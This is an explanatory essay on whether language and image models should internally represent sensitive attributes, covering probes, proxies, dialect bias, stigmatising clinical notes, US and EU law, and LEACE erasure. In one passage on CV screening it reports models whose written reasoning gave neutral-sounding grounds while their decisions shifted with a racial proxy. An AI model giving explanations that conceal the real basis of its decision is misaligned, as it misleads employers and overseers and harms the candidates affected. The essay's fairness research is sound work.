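# Should AI models internally represent sensitive and stigmatised attributes?

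## What it means for a model to represent a sensitive attribute

Language and image models learn from enormous collections of human-made material, which contain a lot of information about people's ethnicity, sex, religion, sexuality, health and body size. As a model learns to predict the next word of a text or match a caption to a picture, it forms internal patterns of numbers that track many of these traits, even though nobody set out to teach them. Researchers can find these patterns and, to some extent, remove them. Researchers in fairness, privacy and content moderation disagree about whether developers should do so. A pattern that lets a hiring system put a group at a disadvantage may also let a moderation system recognise abuse of that group.

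A sensitive attribute is a personal trait that law or ethics treats with special care, such as ethnicity, sexuality, religion or disability. A stigmatised attribute is a trait that attracts social disapproval, such as high body weight, whether or not the law protects it. Many traits are both sensitive and stigmatised.

An employer can screen job applications by giving a language model a job description and a CV and asking whether the candidate should get an interview. This is already a large business. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, list LinkedIn and Indeed among the platforms that deploy such systems.

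### From a CV to a vector

A model computes with numbers, so the software first splits the CV into tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers. In the models researchers usually study, the list has a few thousand entries. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and at each layer a token's vector picks up information from the tokens before it. The vector for the last token of the prompt ends up containing a lot of information about the whole CV, and the model computes its "Yes" or "No" from that vector. A representation is the vector a model computes for an input at some layer, from which an observer can read information about the input.

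Reading it takes some work, because a single entry in the list rarely stands for anything a person could name. A direction often does. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, give the classic example from word vectors:

vector("queen") ≈ vector("king") + v

Here v is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", so it acts as a gender direction. Moving along it changes the word's gender but not its royal meaning. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that models store concepts in this way. This pattern is common but has known exceptions. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and Lee and colleagues note that one well-known set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogy puzzles in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

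To find a direction for an attribute such as gender in a CV screener, researchers usually run the model on many inputs that signal one group and many that signal another, average the vectors for each set, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose each vector had only two entries, and the average was (2, 5) for CVs with women's names and (2, 1) for CVs with men's names. The difference is (0, 4), so the gender direction lies along the second entry. A new CV at (7, 4) scores 4 along that direction, which is closer to the women's average of 5 than to the men's average of 1. The method is the same in real models, whose vectors have thousands of entries. The researcher scales the direction to length one, then takes its dot product with the CV's vector to get the score.

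A probe does a similar job but requires more fitting. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict an attribute from a model's representations. They freeze the model, collect its vectors for CVs whose attribute they know, and adjust weights w and a constant b until σ(w·h + b) matches the known labels, where h is the vector and σ maps any number to between 0 and 1. Then they test the probe on CVs that they did not use to train it. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) describes a probe trained on the vectors for 200 images of visibly male or female people. At an early layer, it predicted the right gender 97% of the time.

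If a sensitive attribute can be predicted with high accuracy from a model's internal vectors, the vectors contain information about it, but the model may not use that information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability methods, points out that a vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Some philosophers would not call this a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025), for example, requires that the model itself be able to use the information. Most technical work uses the term more loosely, for any vector the model computes, and treats whether the model uses the information in it as a separate question.

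### Concept, attribution, use and expression

The sentence "the model represents ethnicity" can mean several things, and arguments about removal often slide from one to another.

| | In the CV screener | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | The model's vectors register that a text concerns, say, Malay people or Malay culture | Compare vectors for texts that differ only in that subject |
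| Attribution | The model assigns the attribute to this particular candidate | Ask the model to guess, or apply a probe to the CV |
| Use | The decision would change if the signal of the attribute changed | Swap the signal, keep the qualifications fixed, and compare decisions |
| Expression | The model's words name the attribute or plainly imply it | Read the answer and any written reasoning |

A model can have the concept of an ethnicity and still fail to attribute it to a person. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 neutral CVs for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 variants by adding languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. None of the CVs included a name, but the models tested still inferred ethnicity with F1 scores between 0.925 and 0.997 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases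 and false alarms). For one of them, Gemini 3 Flash, removing hobbies, volunteering and activities hardly changed the score for ethnicity. When languages were removed too, it fell from 0.972 to 0.130, only slightly above the 0.10 that a model would score by naming the same group for every candidate, with four groups of equal size. The model still had its concept of Malay or Indian ethnicity, since nobody had altered the model, but the CVs no longer contained the cues it needed to apply that concept.

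That experiment shows what a model can infer on request, but not whether it infers anything during another task. To test this, Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave five models pairs of conversations on the same topic and then asked for film recommendations. One conversation in each pair contained cues such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration. Cues associated with Black users and with children shifted the recommendations in all five models, while cues associated with White users shifted them in none. Where the shift was clear, it tended to be larger when the model's internal vectors for the two conversations differed more, with correlations as high as 0.87. Removing a cue's direction during generation could suppress its effect, though how cleanly depended on the model and the attribute. So models do infer sensitive attributes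 without being asked, at least for some groups, and this can affect the answers users receive.

A sensitive attribute can affect a model's internal estimate of competence without detectably changing its decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a direction for expertise by subtracting the average vector for novice statements ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic") from the average for expert ones. Pushing the smallest of their three models along this direction raised the share of candidates it would hire from 49.6% to 74.6%, and pushing it the other way cut the share to 24.8%, so the direction affects hiring decisions. They then tested 111 CVs with names that signalled race and gender. The internal expertise scores differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

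The word "detectable" matters there, because a test on 111 CVs can miss a gap of a few percentage points, and a gap that is absent under one prompt may appear under another. Karvonen and Marks, whose hiring task Fuentes and Mueller adapted, found that models that treated groups alike in a simple test showed differences of up to 12% in interview rates once the prompt included a real company's name and culture statement, or an instruction to accept only the top tenth of candidates. The gaps favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Attribution without use is therefore probably specific to a setting, and a developer cannot assume that it carries over to another.

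The same experiments showed that models can use an attribute without expressing it. In one, the only racial signal was membership of an alumni network, either at a historically Black institution (Howard University or Morehouse College) or at a predominantly White one (Georgetown or Emory). The models' decisions changed with the college, but the reasoning they wrote beforehand gave neutral-sounding grounds, so an employer who checked it would not have found the bias. Asking for explanations may even do harm, since Tan and colleagues found that it widened the gaps between groups for some models.

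A model's answers can also conflict with its internal representations. Marin-Llobet and colleagues showed four image-reading models pictures of workers whose gender was not visible. When asked to describe the scene, the models mostly wrote "the person". When forced to guess the gender, they called the babysitter male in 72 to 97% of images, although the internal vectors for that occupation often leaned female. The measure compares each patch of the image with gendered words, so this leaning may reflect a general association between women and the concept of babysitting rather than a judgement about the person pictured.

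### Ethnicity, sexuality and body size

In *Understanding stigma consciousness*, Flöther and Degner (2026) define a group as stigmatised when society devalues it and it also has less access to money, education and work. The 18 American groups they surveyed include African American, homosexual and overweight people. They use a scheme in which stigmas differ along six dimensions, including how easily a person can conceal the trait and how far others hold the person responsible for it. Ethnicity, sexuality and body size differ greatly on some of these dimensions, and the law also treats them differently.

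In the United States, weight has much less legal protection than race or sexual orientation. Federal law does not list weight as a protected characteristic, according to the law firm Akerman, and Michigan is the only state with a statute against weight discrimination, in force since 1976. Washington State reached a similar position through a court decision in 2019, according to the labour law blog OnLabor. In November 2023, New York City added height and weight to a law that already covered race and sexual orientation. New Jersey's law also covers race and sexual orientation, and a bill to add height and weight passed the state's Senate in February 2026 and went on to an Assembly committee. Under the existing New Jersey law, an employer whose screening model marks down gay applicants is exposed to a discrimination claim, but an employer whose model marks down heavy applicants may well not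 be, unless the weight counts as a disability.

A developer who works only from the legal list will therefore miss some stigmatised traits. This may be happening in practice. *Melange* (2026), a test of bias in 23 image-reading models, found the highest fairness scores for race and religion and the lowest for age and appearance. Developers may have put more effort into some traits than others, but the test did not establish the cause, and other explanations are possible.

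The attributes that are easiest to detect in person may not be the easiest for a model to detect. Among people, body size is visible, sexuality usually is not, and ethnicity sometimes is. Someone with a concealable trait has some control over who knows about it, which *The identity group as a source of social influence* describes as a way for sexual minorities to avoid rejection. A text model reading a CV will seldom find any trace of the candidate's weight, but it may well infer ethnicity from the languages listed, and a line about volunteering for a gay helpline could suggest sexuality even if the candidate meant only to list experience. If the model also has a photograph, body size becomes the easiest of the three to detect.

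The traits also differ in how often they are legitimately relevant to a task. Weight matters for drug doses, the fit of a coat and the load on a ladder, and both the Michigan statute and the New Jersey bill let employers consider weight when a job requires it. Ethnicity and sexuality almost never affect whether someone can do a job, but they are relevant to other tasks the same model may perform, such as translating a dialect, answering a health question or judging whether a message is a slur.

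### What developers can do

Developers have six broad options, which they can combine.

- Withhold the attribute from the input, by deleting names, pronouns and photographs before the model receives the CV. This aims at attribution, and other details can defeat it: *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found gender still strongly recoverable from German CVs, written by language models, after anonymisation and a pass to make the wording gender-neutral.
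- Filter the training data, so that the model learns less about the attribute in the first place. This is the one option that goes after the concept at its source.
- Erase the attribute from the representations, changing the vectors so that a probe can no longer predict it while other information survives.
- Edit the representations at run time. Karvonen and Marks moved each vector to a neutral midpoint along the race and gender directions while the model processed the CV.
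- Monitor the representations, leaving them in place and using a probe or a direction as an alarm. Fuentes and Mueller propose research on this as a way to catch bias before it reaches an output.
- Leave the representations alone and test the outputs. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) did this for thirteen models and found gender gaps that ran from 1.92 percentage points in favour of men to 5.80 in favour of women, with no detectable gap in two models.

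The case for removing sensitive attributes from a model rests on discrimination, privacy and stigma. A model that cannot tell which candidates are Malay cannot treat them worse for being Malay. Models can also infer age, sex, income and location from ordinary writing, and *Beyond PII* (2025) reports that tools which strip names and places from a text do poorly against implicit clues, such as a landmark that gives away the city. Finally, a model may link a group to something degrading, which can affect results in ways nobody thought to test. For example, OpenAI found a unit in its image model CLIP that responded to the Middle East and was also associated with terrorism.

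The main argument against removal is that a model may need the concept to behave well. Schröder, Vaquet and Hammer observe in *Linearity of Sensitive Concepts in Language Models* that knowledge of marginalised groups might help a model produce fairer and generally better results, and that under-representing those groups could itself do harm. A moderation model with no concept of homosexuality would struggle to recognise a message that mocks someone for being gay without using a known slur. The CV screener has a similar problem, because it would have to understand what a candidate did in five years of running a support service for gay teenagers and score that as management experience.

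## Fairness and legal arguments about hiding an attribute

The simplest way to stop a hiring model from discriminating by ethnicity is to leave ethnicity out of its inputs. Under this rule, which researchers call fairness through unawareness, a decision is fair if the protected attribute is not among the inputs, whatever the other inputs are.

For a model that works from a table of facts about each applicant, let A be the protected attribute and X all the other columns. The model satisfies the rule if its decision is a function f(X) in which A does not appear. Text has no columns, so the survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) restates the rule as an equation:

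M(X; θ) = M(X∖A; θ)

M is the language model, θ its learned weights, X the full prompt, and X∖A the same prompt without any explicit mention of the social group. A CV screener passes if it gives the same answer with and without the words "Malay woman". Both versions of the definition cover only explicit mentions, so the rest of the input may still reveal the group.

A model that never receives an applicant's religion cannot rely on it directly, and an employer can demonstrate this by showing the list of inputs. A rejected applicant or a judge can check that list without knowing how the model works. Leaving out an attribute also spares people from disclosing it. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) points out that some applicants withhold their gender when the other sex dominates a field, because they fear discrimination. An employer also cannot leak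 information about sexuality that it never collected.

### How a proxy restores the disparity

The standard objection to hiding an attribute is that other inputs contain the same information. Features that correlate with the attribute, such as a postcode, a surname or a dialect, are called proxies. Dwork and colleagues raised the problem in *Fairness Through Awareness* (2012), and Hardt and colleagues and Barocas and Selbst took it up in 2016. They call it redundant encoding, meaning that the data contain the attribute several times over, so deleting one copy leaves the others. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) note in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies* that the name on a CV can reveal gender by itself, and that browsing history can reveal it through many small clues together.

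Suppose 500 people from a Blue group and 500 from a Green group applied to a company, and the two groups were equally well qualified. Out of prejudice, managers hired 60% of the Blues and 30% of the Greens. In this city, 80% of the Blues live in the north and 80% of the Greens live in the south. The company now trains a model on those hiring decisions, after deleting group membership from the data but keeping postcodes.

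| Postcode | Blue applicants | Green applicants | Blues hired | Greens hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 400 | 100 | 240 | 30 | 270 of 500 (54%) |
| South | 100 | 400 | 60 | 120 | 180 of 500 (36%) |

The model learns to give northerners a score of 54% and southerners 36%. If the company interviews everyone who scores above 50%, it interviews everyone from the north and nobody from the south. That is 80% of Blues and 20% of Greens, a gap of 60 points, while the managers' gap was 30. A model with access to group membership would have produced an even wider gap, because it would have scored Blues at 60% and Greens at 30%, and the company would have interviewed every Blue and no Greens. Hiding the attribute therefore reduced the disparity but still left it wider than the managers', and the company can truthfully say that it didn't give the model anyone's group membership.

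Combining proxies also makes a person's group easier to infer. Postcode alone identifies it correctly 80% of the time. Suppose the applicant's school is an equally strong clue, and that school and postcode are independent within each group. Then 64% of Blues (0.8 × 0.8) but only 4% of Greens (0.2 × 0.2) have both a northern postcode and a typically Blue school, so someone with both has a 94% chance (0.64 / 0.68) of being Blue. A third clue of the same strength, also independent within each group, raises this to 98%.

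The harm in this example comes from both the proxy and the prejudiced decisions that the model learned to copy. If the managers had hired on merit, postcode would not have helped the model predict their decisions. Ceccon and colleagues studied such combinations by corrupting the training data in seven datasets, on subjects such as income, credit and reoffending, and testing the resulting models on uncorrupted data. They found that proxies combined with biased labels could be far more harmful than having too few examples from the disadvantaged group, the problem that earlier research had tended to emphasise.

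Hiding the attribute also makes the problem harder to find. The company can calculate the 80% and 20% figures only if it knows which applicants are Green. The usual statistical tests of fairness also require knowing each person's group. Demographic parity compares how often each group receives a favourable decision, and equality of opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed, makes the same comparison among qualified people only. Without demographic data, a company has to guess people's groups or give up on both tests.

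Dwork and colleagues argued that similar people should receive similar decisions, and that this can require knowing which group a person belongs to. In their example, one group steers its most talented students towards engineering, while the other steers its most talented towards finance. A recruiter who doesn't know this and looks for finance students in both groups will miss the most talented students in the first group.

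### Measuring how much a feature reveals

A developer worried about proxies could try to measure and weaken them. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, Sharma (2026), who works for the lending company Upstart, proposes a method for lenders. Lenders often sort variables into green, yellow and red lists but have little guidance on which variables belong in each.

The method measures a feature's proxy capacity, which is the extent to which someone could reconstruct the protected attribute from that feature. Sharma looks at the feature's most revealing values rather than its average, because a feature can reveal little about most people and still give a few away completely. The test flags a feature X as a proxy when

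max over R of P(member of the group | X is in R) ≥ T

where R is a set of values, such as the southern postcodes, and T is a threshold. A single threshold would protect small groups badly. With T at 0.95 and a group that makes up half the population, the test flags a feature once some set of values is 19 times as common among members as among non-members. For a group that makes up 3% of the population, the values would have to be about 614 times as common. Sharma therefore fixes this ratio, B, and works out the threshold from B and the group's share of the population, π:

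T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Southern postcodes are four times as common among Greens as among Blues. If the company sets B at 3, the test flags postcode, because 80% of southerners are Green and the threshold is 0.75. With B at 10, the threshold is 0.91 and postcode passes. Sharma lets the organisation choose B and suggests using features that reviewers have already accepted, such as credit scores, as reference points.

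The company can adjust a flagged feature instead of deleting it. An adjuster, which may be a small neural network, uses the applicant's other features to compute a correction to add to the flagged one. It is trained to keep both the proxy capacity and the correction small. Sharma's example is the length of a person's credit history, which helps a lender but can reveal age. Trimming the values could hide the age and keep some of the useful signal. In tests on synthetic data and one public dataset, adjusted features had less proxy capacity than the originals, and using them gave better predictions than deleting the flagged features.

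The test's weakness is that it checks features one at a time. With B at 10, postcode and school each pass, but the combination of the two is 16 times as common in one group as in the other. Sharma distinguishes such complex proxies from simple ones and claims to deal only with the simple ones. The company also needs group labels, or estimates of them, to find the proxies and train the adjuster, even if the attribute is hidden from the model.

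### Language models and dialect

Sharma's test assumes a table of separate features, but a language model reads text. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) argues that such models cannot satisfy unawareness, because sensitive attributes appear throughout the ordinary writing they learn from and respond to. It cites work by Staab and colleagues in which ChatGPT, Claude and other models easily guessed personal characteristics from Reddit profiles. Deleting the clues can distort a text or make it incoherent, and nobody could delete them for every attribute across a large body of writing without losing information the model needs to perform well. Writers may also not have consented to having their words changed.

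This seems right for a general assistant but too strong for some narrow tasks. For example, Tan and colleagues' stripped-down CVs hid ethnicity almost completely from one model, but they listed no languages, which would make them useless for many jobs.

Dialect is especially hard to hide because it can show in every sentence a person writes. Hofmann and colleagues published the best-known study of this in *Nature* in 2024. They gave models texts in standard American English and in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a dialect with its own consistent grammar, and compared what the models associated with the writers. According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), the models expressed fairly positive stereotypes of African Americans when the prompt named the group, but negative judgements when only the dialect implied it. The gap was especially large in newer models of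 the time, such as GPT-4, which had been trained with human feedback. That training seems to have changed how models described a named group without removing the underlying association.

Those models are now old, but newer ones show the same pattern. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in the United States, Europe and China. All 19 rated AAVE texts as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less hireable, and the difference in hireability was statistically significant in 14 of them. Sixteen rated the writers as less intelligent, significantly so in 11. Discrimination was less uniform when a name was the only signal of race. The intelligence ratings cannot be defended as a description of convention, though the ratings for professional tone might be, since many employers do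 treat AAVE as informal.

*From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) reports a test of ten models in September of that year. The models associated both AAVE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives related to housing than standard American English with the same meaning. The pattern reversed in some contexts for Nigerian Standard English, which signals the same nationality and race as Pidgin but has more prestige in Nigeria. This suggests that race only partly explains the associations. If models partly penalise speech for its low prestige, erasing race from their representations could leave that part of the penalty in place.

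All these studies measure associations and ratings. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), another study of AAVE, acknowledges that such findings do not show how much the bias affects final decisions in real use, where other software or a person acts on the model's output.

### Tasks that call for treating groups differently

So far the dispute has been about whether hiding an attribute makes a model ignore it. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, question whether a model should always ignore it. They found that 32 of the 37 fairness tests for language models they reviewed assumed that a fair model treats all groups the same. But the US military draft, for instance, applies to men and not to women, and a model that treats the sexes alike will get this wrong.

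Their own benchmark has eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. Four sets are about facts: the religious make-up of countries, which groups are over-represented in which occupations, US discrimination law, and who could reasonably claim asylum. One legal question concerns a clothes shop that bans headwear. The model should know that the shop may refuse to let a job candidate wear a baseball cap but has to accommodate a hijab. The other four sets are about values. One question describes two men in a lawyer's office and asks whether it would be more harmful to assume that the one with a new briefcase or the one in a wheelchair had not understood the discussion.

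Models receive two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the "different" questions that a model answers correctly. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of "same" questions in which the model wrongly separated the groups. Suppose a model gets 700 of the 1,000 "different" questions right and wrongly separates the groups in 300 of the 1,000 "same" questions. Its difference awareness is 0.7, and its contextual awareness is 700 / (700 + 300), also 0.7. Random guessing gives one third on both.

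The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o looked almost perfectly fair on two established tests, scoring 0.95 or higher, but seldom scored above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

Three of the larger models then received four debiasing instructions from earlier research, such as a request not to rely on stereotypes. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. It fell most on questions about values, but also on factual questions. After an instruction to be fair, a model that had correctly identified women as over-represented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was. The exception was asylum, possibly because the instructions led models to choose one religious group instead of denying asylum to both.

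Telling models the opposite, that fairness does not mean treating groups the same, raised difference awareness on the value questions but generally lowered contextual awareness. The model in the example might go from 700 to 800 correct distinctions but also from 300 to 500 wrong ones, cutting its contextual awareness from 0.7 to 0.62. No single instruction seems able to make a model distinguish between groups only when appropriate.

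The results on values will mainly persuade people who share those values. In one set, for example, the answer scored as correct favours a greater effort to recruit Black Americans into well-paid occupations where they are under-represented. The factual results are harder to dismiss, although the models are about two years old and multiple-choice answers may not predict what a model does in ordinary use. The evidence about removal is also indirect, since the instructions changed the prompt and not the models' representations, but it does show that pressure to ignore groups can make a model wrong about the world.

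These questions name the groups, so they test whether a model has the concept and applies it. Whether the model should work out a particular person's ethnicity is a separate issue. A developer could accept the whole argument and still want to stop a hiring model from attributing an ethnicity to a candidate.

### Obesity in a clinical note

Sometimes a person's attribute matters. A doctor treating knee pain needs to know that the patient is heavy, because weight puts load on the joint and affects the risks of surgery. The doctor does not need the disparaging remarks that the patient's notes may also contain. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested how such remarks affect language models when the medical facts stay the same.

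The researchers wrote a neutral note for each of four stigmatised conditions: obesity, sickle cell disease, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia. The obesity note describes a patient with type 2 diabetes, a body mass index (BMI) of 40 and three months of knee pain, who asks for an MRI scan and a referral to orthopaedics. They then substituted up to 21 words, phrases or sentences that cast doubt on, blamed or maligned the patient. In the altered obesity note, he "claims" that his symptoms have not improved and "failed" to start the therapy his doctor recommended. The doctor also describes him as "morbidly obese" instead of "middle-aged", although both notes give his BMI as 40.

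Nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read 15 versions of each note, with different amounts and types of stigmatising language. Each version had 128 variants with different patient details such as name, age, gender and race, making 1,920 queries per model and condition. For the knee pain, the models could continue the current care (0 points), order an MRI (50), refer the patient to a surgeon (50), or do both (100).

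Stigmatising language moved all nine models towards less intensive care. A single sentence changed decisions significantly, and more sentences increased the effect. Obesity was the second most affected condition, after fibromyalgia. The language influenced decisions far more than the patient's race, gender, age or name. The researchers tried two remedies on the most affected model for each condition. Longer reasoning reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it, and asking the model to rewrite the note neutrally before deciding worked less well.

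The patient's BMI was the same in both notes, so BMI alone cannot explain the difference in care. Erasing body size from the model's representations would remove a fact the doctor needs and leave the words "claims" and "failed" in the note. For this problem, the developer would do better to target the disparaging tone.

The study does not fully separate fact from tone. "Morbidly obese" disparages the patient but also restates his weight, and "poor effort" in a movement test means something different from "limited by discomfort". The study did not include a slimmer patient with the same knee condition, so it cannot show whether models also discount a heavy patient's pain when the note is neutral. The scoring also gives the most points to the most extensive care, which is not always the best.

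Huang and colleagues also had the models fill in a questionnaire about their attitude to the patient. Scores fell for every model and every condition, and the researchers concluded that the models' underlying representation of the patient had deteriorated. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because the questionnaire measured what the models expressed, and the researchers did not examine the models' internal vectors.

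### What the law requires

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means using a protected attribute, or a proxy for it, to make a decision. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral process produces disproportionate outcomes for different groups. The risk of a disparate treatment claim gives a company a reason to keep the attribute out of its model, but the risk of a disparate impact claim gives it a reason to compare outcomes by group, which requires the attribute. A common check is the adverse impact ratio, which divides one group's selection rate by the other's. In the hiring example it is 20% / 80%, or 0.25, and US regulators have traditionally treated anything below 0.8 as a warning sign.

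The conflict is sharpest in lending. Under US rules, creditors are expected to be fair without collecting or using information about an applicant's race, religion or sex. Lenders therefore often estimate race from surnames and addresses when they check for disparities, as Sharma describes, and may run a second model to guess the race they hide from their credit model.

Recent legal changes in the United States favour hiding sensitive attributes. Wang, Phan and colleagues point to the Supreme Court's decision against race-conscious university admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, though they add that the trend does not necessarily prohibit algorithms that take groups into account. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact rules. But the order cannot repeal the Civil Rights Act, which allows private plaintiffs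 to bring disparate impact claims over employment.

Article 9 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Body size is not on the list, but a BMI in a medical record would count as health data. The prohibition applies to data about identifiable people, so a model's general concept of homosexuality seems to fall outside it. Article 9 probably does cover a guess that a particular candidate is gay, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that the article includes data that indirectly reveal someone's sexual orientation.

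Article 4a of the EU's AI Act allows providers of high-risk systems, which include CV screeners, to "exceptionally" process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The first of several conditions, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 4a AI Act*, is that other data, including synthetic data, would not be effective. This condition could be hard to meet in hiring, where researchers regularly find bias using invented CVs.

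Article 4a came with the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 24 July 2026 and now in force. The law firm Orrick, in its *EU AI Act Update* (2026), lists a wider legal basis for bias detection among the main changes. The National Law Review reported that the EU's data protection bodies recommended in January that the use of sensitive data to detect bias remain limited to what is "strictly necessary", and Article 4a uses those words for high-risk systems. The digital rights group EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), still objects that the package weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data. The package also delayed key obligations for many high-risk systems, in the category that includes recruitment, until 2 December 2027. A European developer of a CV screener may therefore be allowed to use sensitive data to look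 for bias well before the Act requires it to check for bias.

Changes to the GDPR itself are still only proposals. One would give developers a legal ground to keep sensitive data in an AI system when removing it would take disproportionate effort, provided they protect the data and document what they do, according to Digital Watch's *Proposed GDPR changes target AI development*. The EU's member states agreed their negotiating position on the wider package on 21 October 2026. Their position would keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, and would let developers train AI on personal data without consent if they have a legitimate interest. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and the text could change a lot before then.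 If the clause on disproportionate effort survives, EU law will recognise that developers cannot always remove sensitive information from an AI system.

### Erasing the attribute after the proxies have combined

Someone who favours removal can accept most of these criticisms but reply that they apply to hiding the attribute at the input, whereas erasure happens later. By the middle layers, a language model has combined the postcode, school, languages and writing style into one vector, and a developer can change that vector so that it no longer predicts the applicant's group, without needing a list of proxies. At B = 10, postcode and school would each pass Sharma's test, but a vector that combined them would fail because their combined ratio is 16. Erasure could remove what separates Blues from Greens and keep other useful information in the same clues, such as the length of the applicant's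 commute. It could also catch cues that no tool for deleting names would find, such as the alumni networks that changed decisions in Karvonen and Marks's experiments.

The reply also addresses much of the measurement problem. The developer uses group labels to work out what to erase and can keep using them in audits, but the deployed screener never receives them. Article 4a covers correcting bias as well as detecting it, so EU law may allow the developer to use the labels this way if the strict conditions are met.

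Developers can also restrict erasure to particular tasks. A company could erase ethnicity from a model's vectors when the model screens CVs, but not when it answers questions about discrimination law. This would answer much of the criticism from Wang, Phan and colleagues. It would not help in the case of the patient's knee, where the task itself requires the sensitive information, and it would not remove a penalty for low-prestige speech unless the developer targeted that separately.

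The reply also assumes that the attribute can be separated from what the model is supposed to predict. In the hiring example it can, because Blues and Greens were equally qualified. But suppose the job required a driving licence, and 60% of Blues and 40% of Greens had one. Any vector that encoded exactly who had a licence would also contain some information about who was Blue.

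## What theorems prove about erasing an attribute

Suppose the two groups are the same size, but the licence gap is wider, so that 70% of Blue applicants and 30% of Green applicants have a driving licence, and that the screener's vector for each applicant has only two entries. W is 1 for people with a licence and 0 for everyone else, and Z is 1 for Blues and 0 for Greens. The company wants to erase Z and keep W. The theorems apply to this small vector as they do to a real one, and the arithmetic is easy to check by hand.

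An eraser takes a vector X and returns an altered vector X′. Whether the erasure has worked depends on the classifier used to recover the attribute from X′, since a neural network can detect patterns that a simple probe cannot. Most of the theory deals with linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the vector's entries, because researchers can prove exactly when those classifiers fail.

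### Linear guardedness

A vector X′ linearly guards Z if no linear classifier that predicts Z from X′ has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. This must hold for every loss function that is convex in the prediction, including the cross-entropy and squared-error losses normally used to train probes. In the example, the best constant guess gives every applicant a 50% chance of being Blue.

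Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that linear guardedness holds exactly when every group has the same average vector. With two groups, this is the same as saying that no entry has any covariance with the attribute, because

Cov(X, Z) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

where p is the share of Blues, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of Blues and Greens.

The proof covers both directions. Suppose the two groups have the same average vector. A linear classifier's average output for a group is its output at the group's average vector, so both groups get the same average output. Under a convex loss, replacing a group's outputs with their average never increases the expected loss. The classifier would therefore do at least as well if it gave everyone that shared average as a constant guess.

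If the averages differ, the classifier can beat the best constant guess. At that guess, where every entry of the vector has zero weight, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is −Cov(X, Z). Since this is not zero, moving the weights a small step in the direction of the covariance lowers the loss. For the applicants' original vectors, the covariance is (0.1, 0.25), so a probe can detect the group from W as well as from Z.

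### Deriving LEACE

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) multiplies each vector X by a matrix P and adds a constant. The result's covariance with the attribute Z is P times Cov(X, Z), so to remove it, P must map Cov(X, Z) to zero. This makes the averages of the two groups equal. Many matrices do this, including the zero matrix. LEACE uses the one that moves the vectors least, measured by average squared distance.

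Setting each vector's component along that line to zero can change the vectors more than necessary, as an example from Belrose and colleagues shows. One entry, X₁, is 1 or −1 at random, the attribute Z is independently 1 or −1, and another entry is X₂ = X₁ + Z. Everything the vector contains about Z is in X₂. Setting X₂ to zero moves the vectors by an average squared distance of 2. Replacing X₂ with X₁, which is a decent guess at X₂, removes Z just as completely but moves them by an average squared distance of only 1. The best eraser therefore uses the correlations between entries to restore whatever it can.

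LEACE does this in three steps:

1. Whiten the vectors. Subtract the overall average μ and multiply by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the entries. Every direction now has variance 1, and directions at right angles are uncorrelated.
2. Find the one direction u = Σ^(−1/2) Cov(X, Z) that carries the covariance with the attribute, and project it out of each whitened vector. What is left has no covariance with Z.
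3. Undo the whitening by multiplying by Σ^(1/2), and add μ back.

As a single formula:

X′ = X − Σ^(1/2) P_u Σ^(−1/2) (X − μ)

P_u is the projection onto u. (If Σ has no inverse, a pseudoinverse takes its place.) Whitening removes the correlations that made the obvious choice wasteful. In whitened space, the component along u is uncorrelated with the rest of the vector, so the rest can't help restore it.

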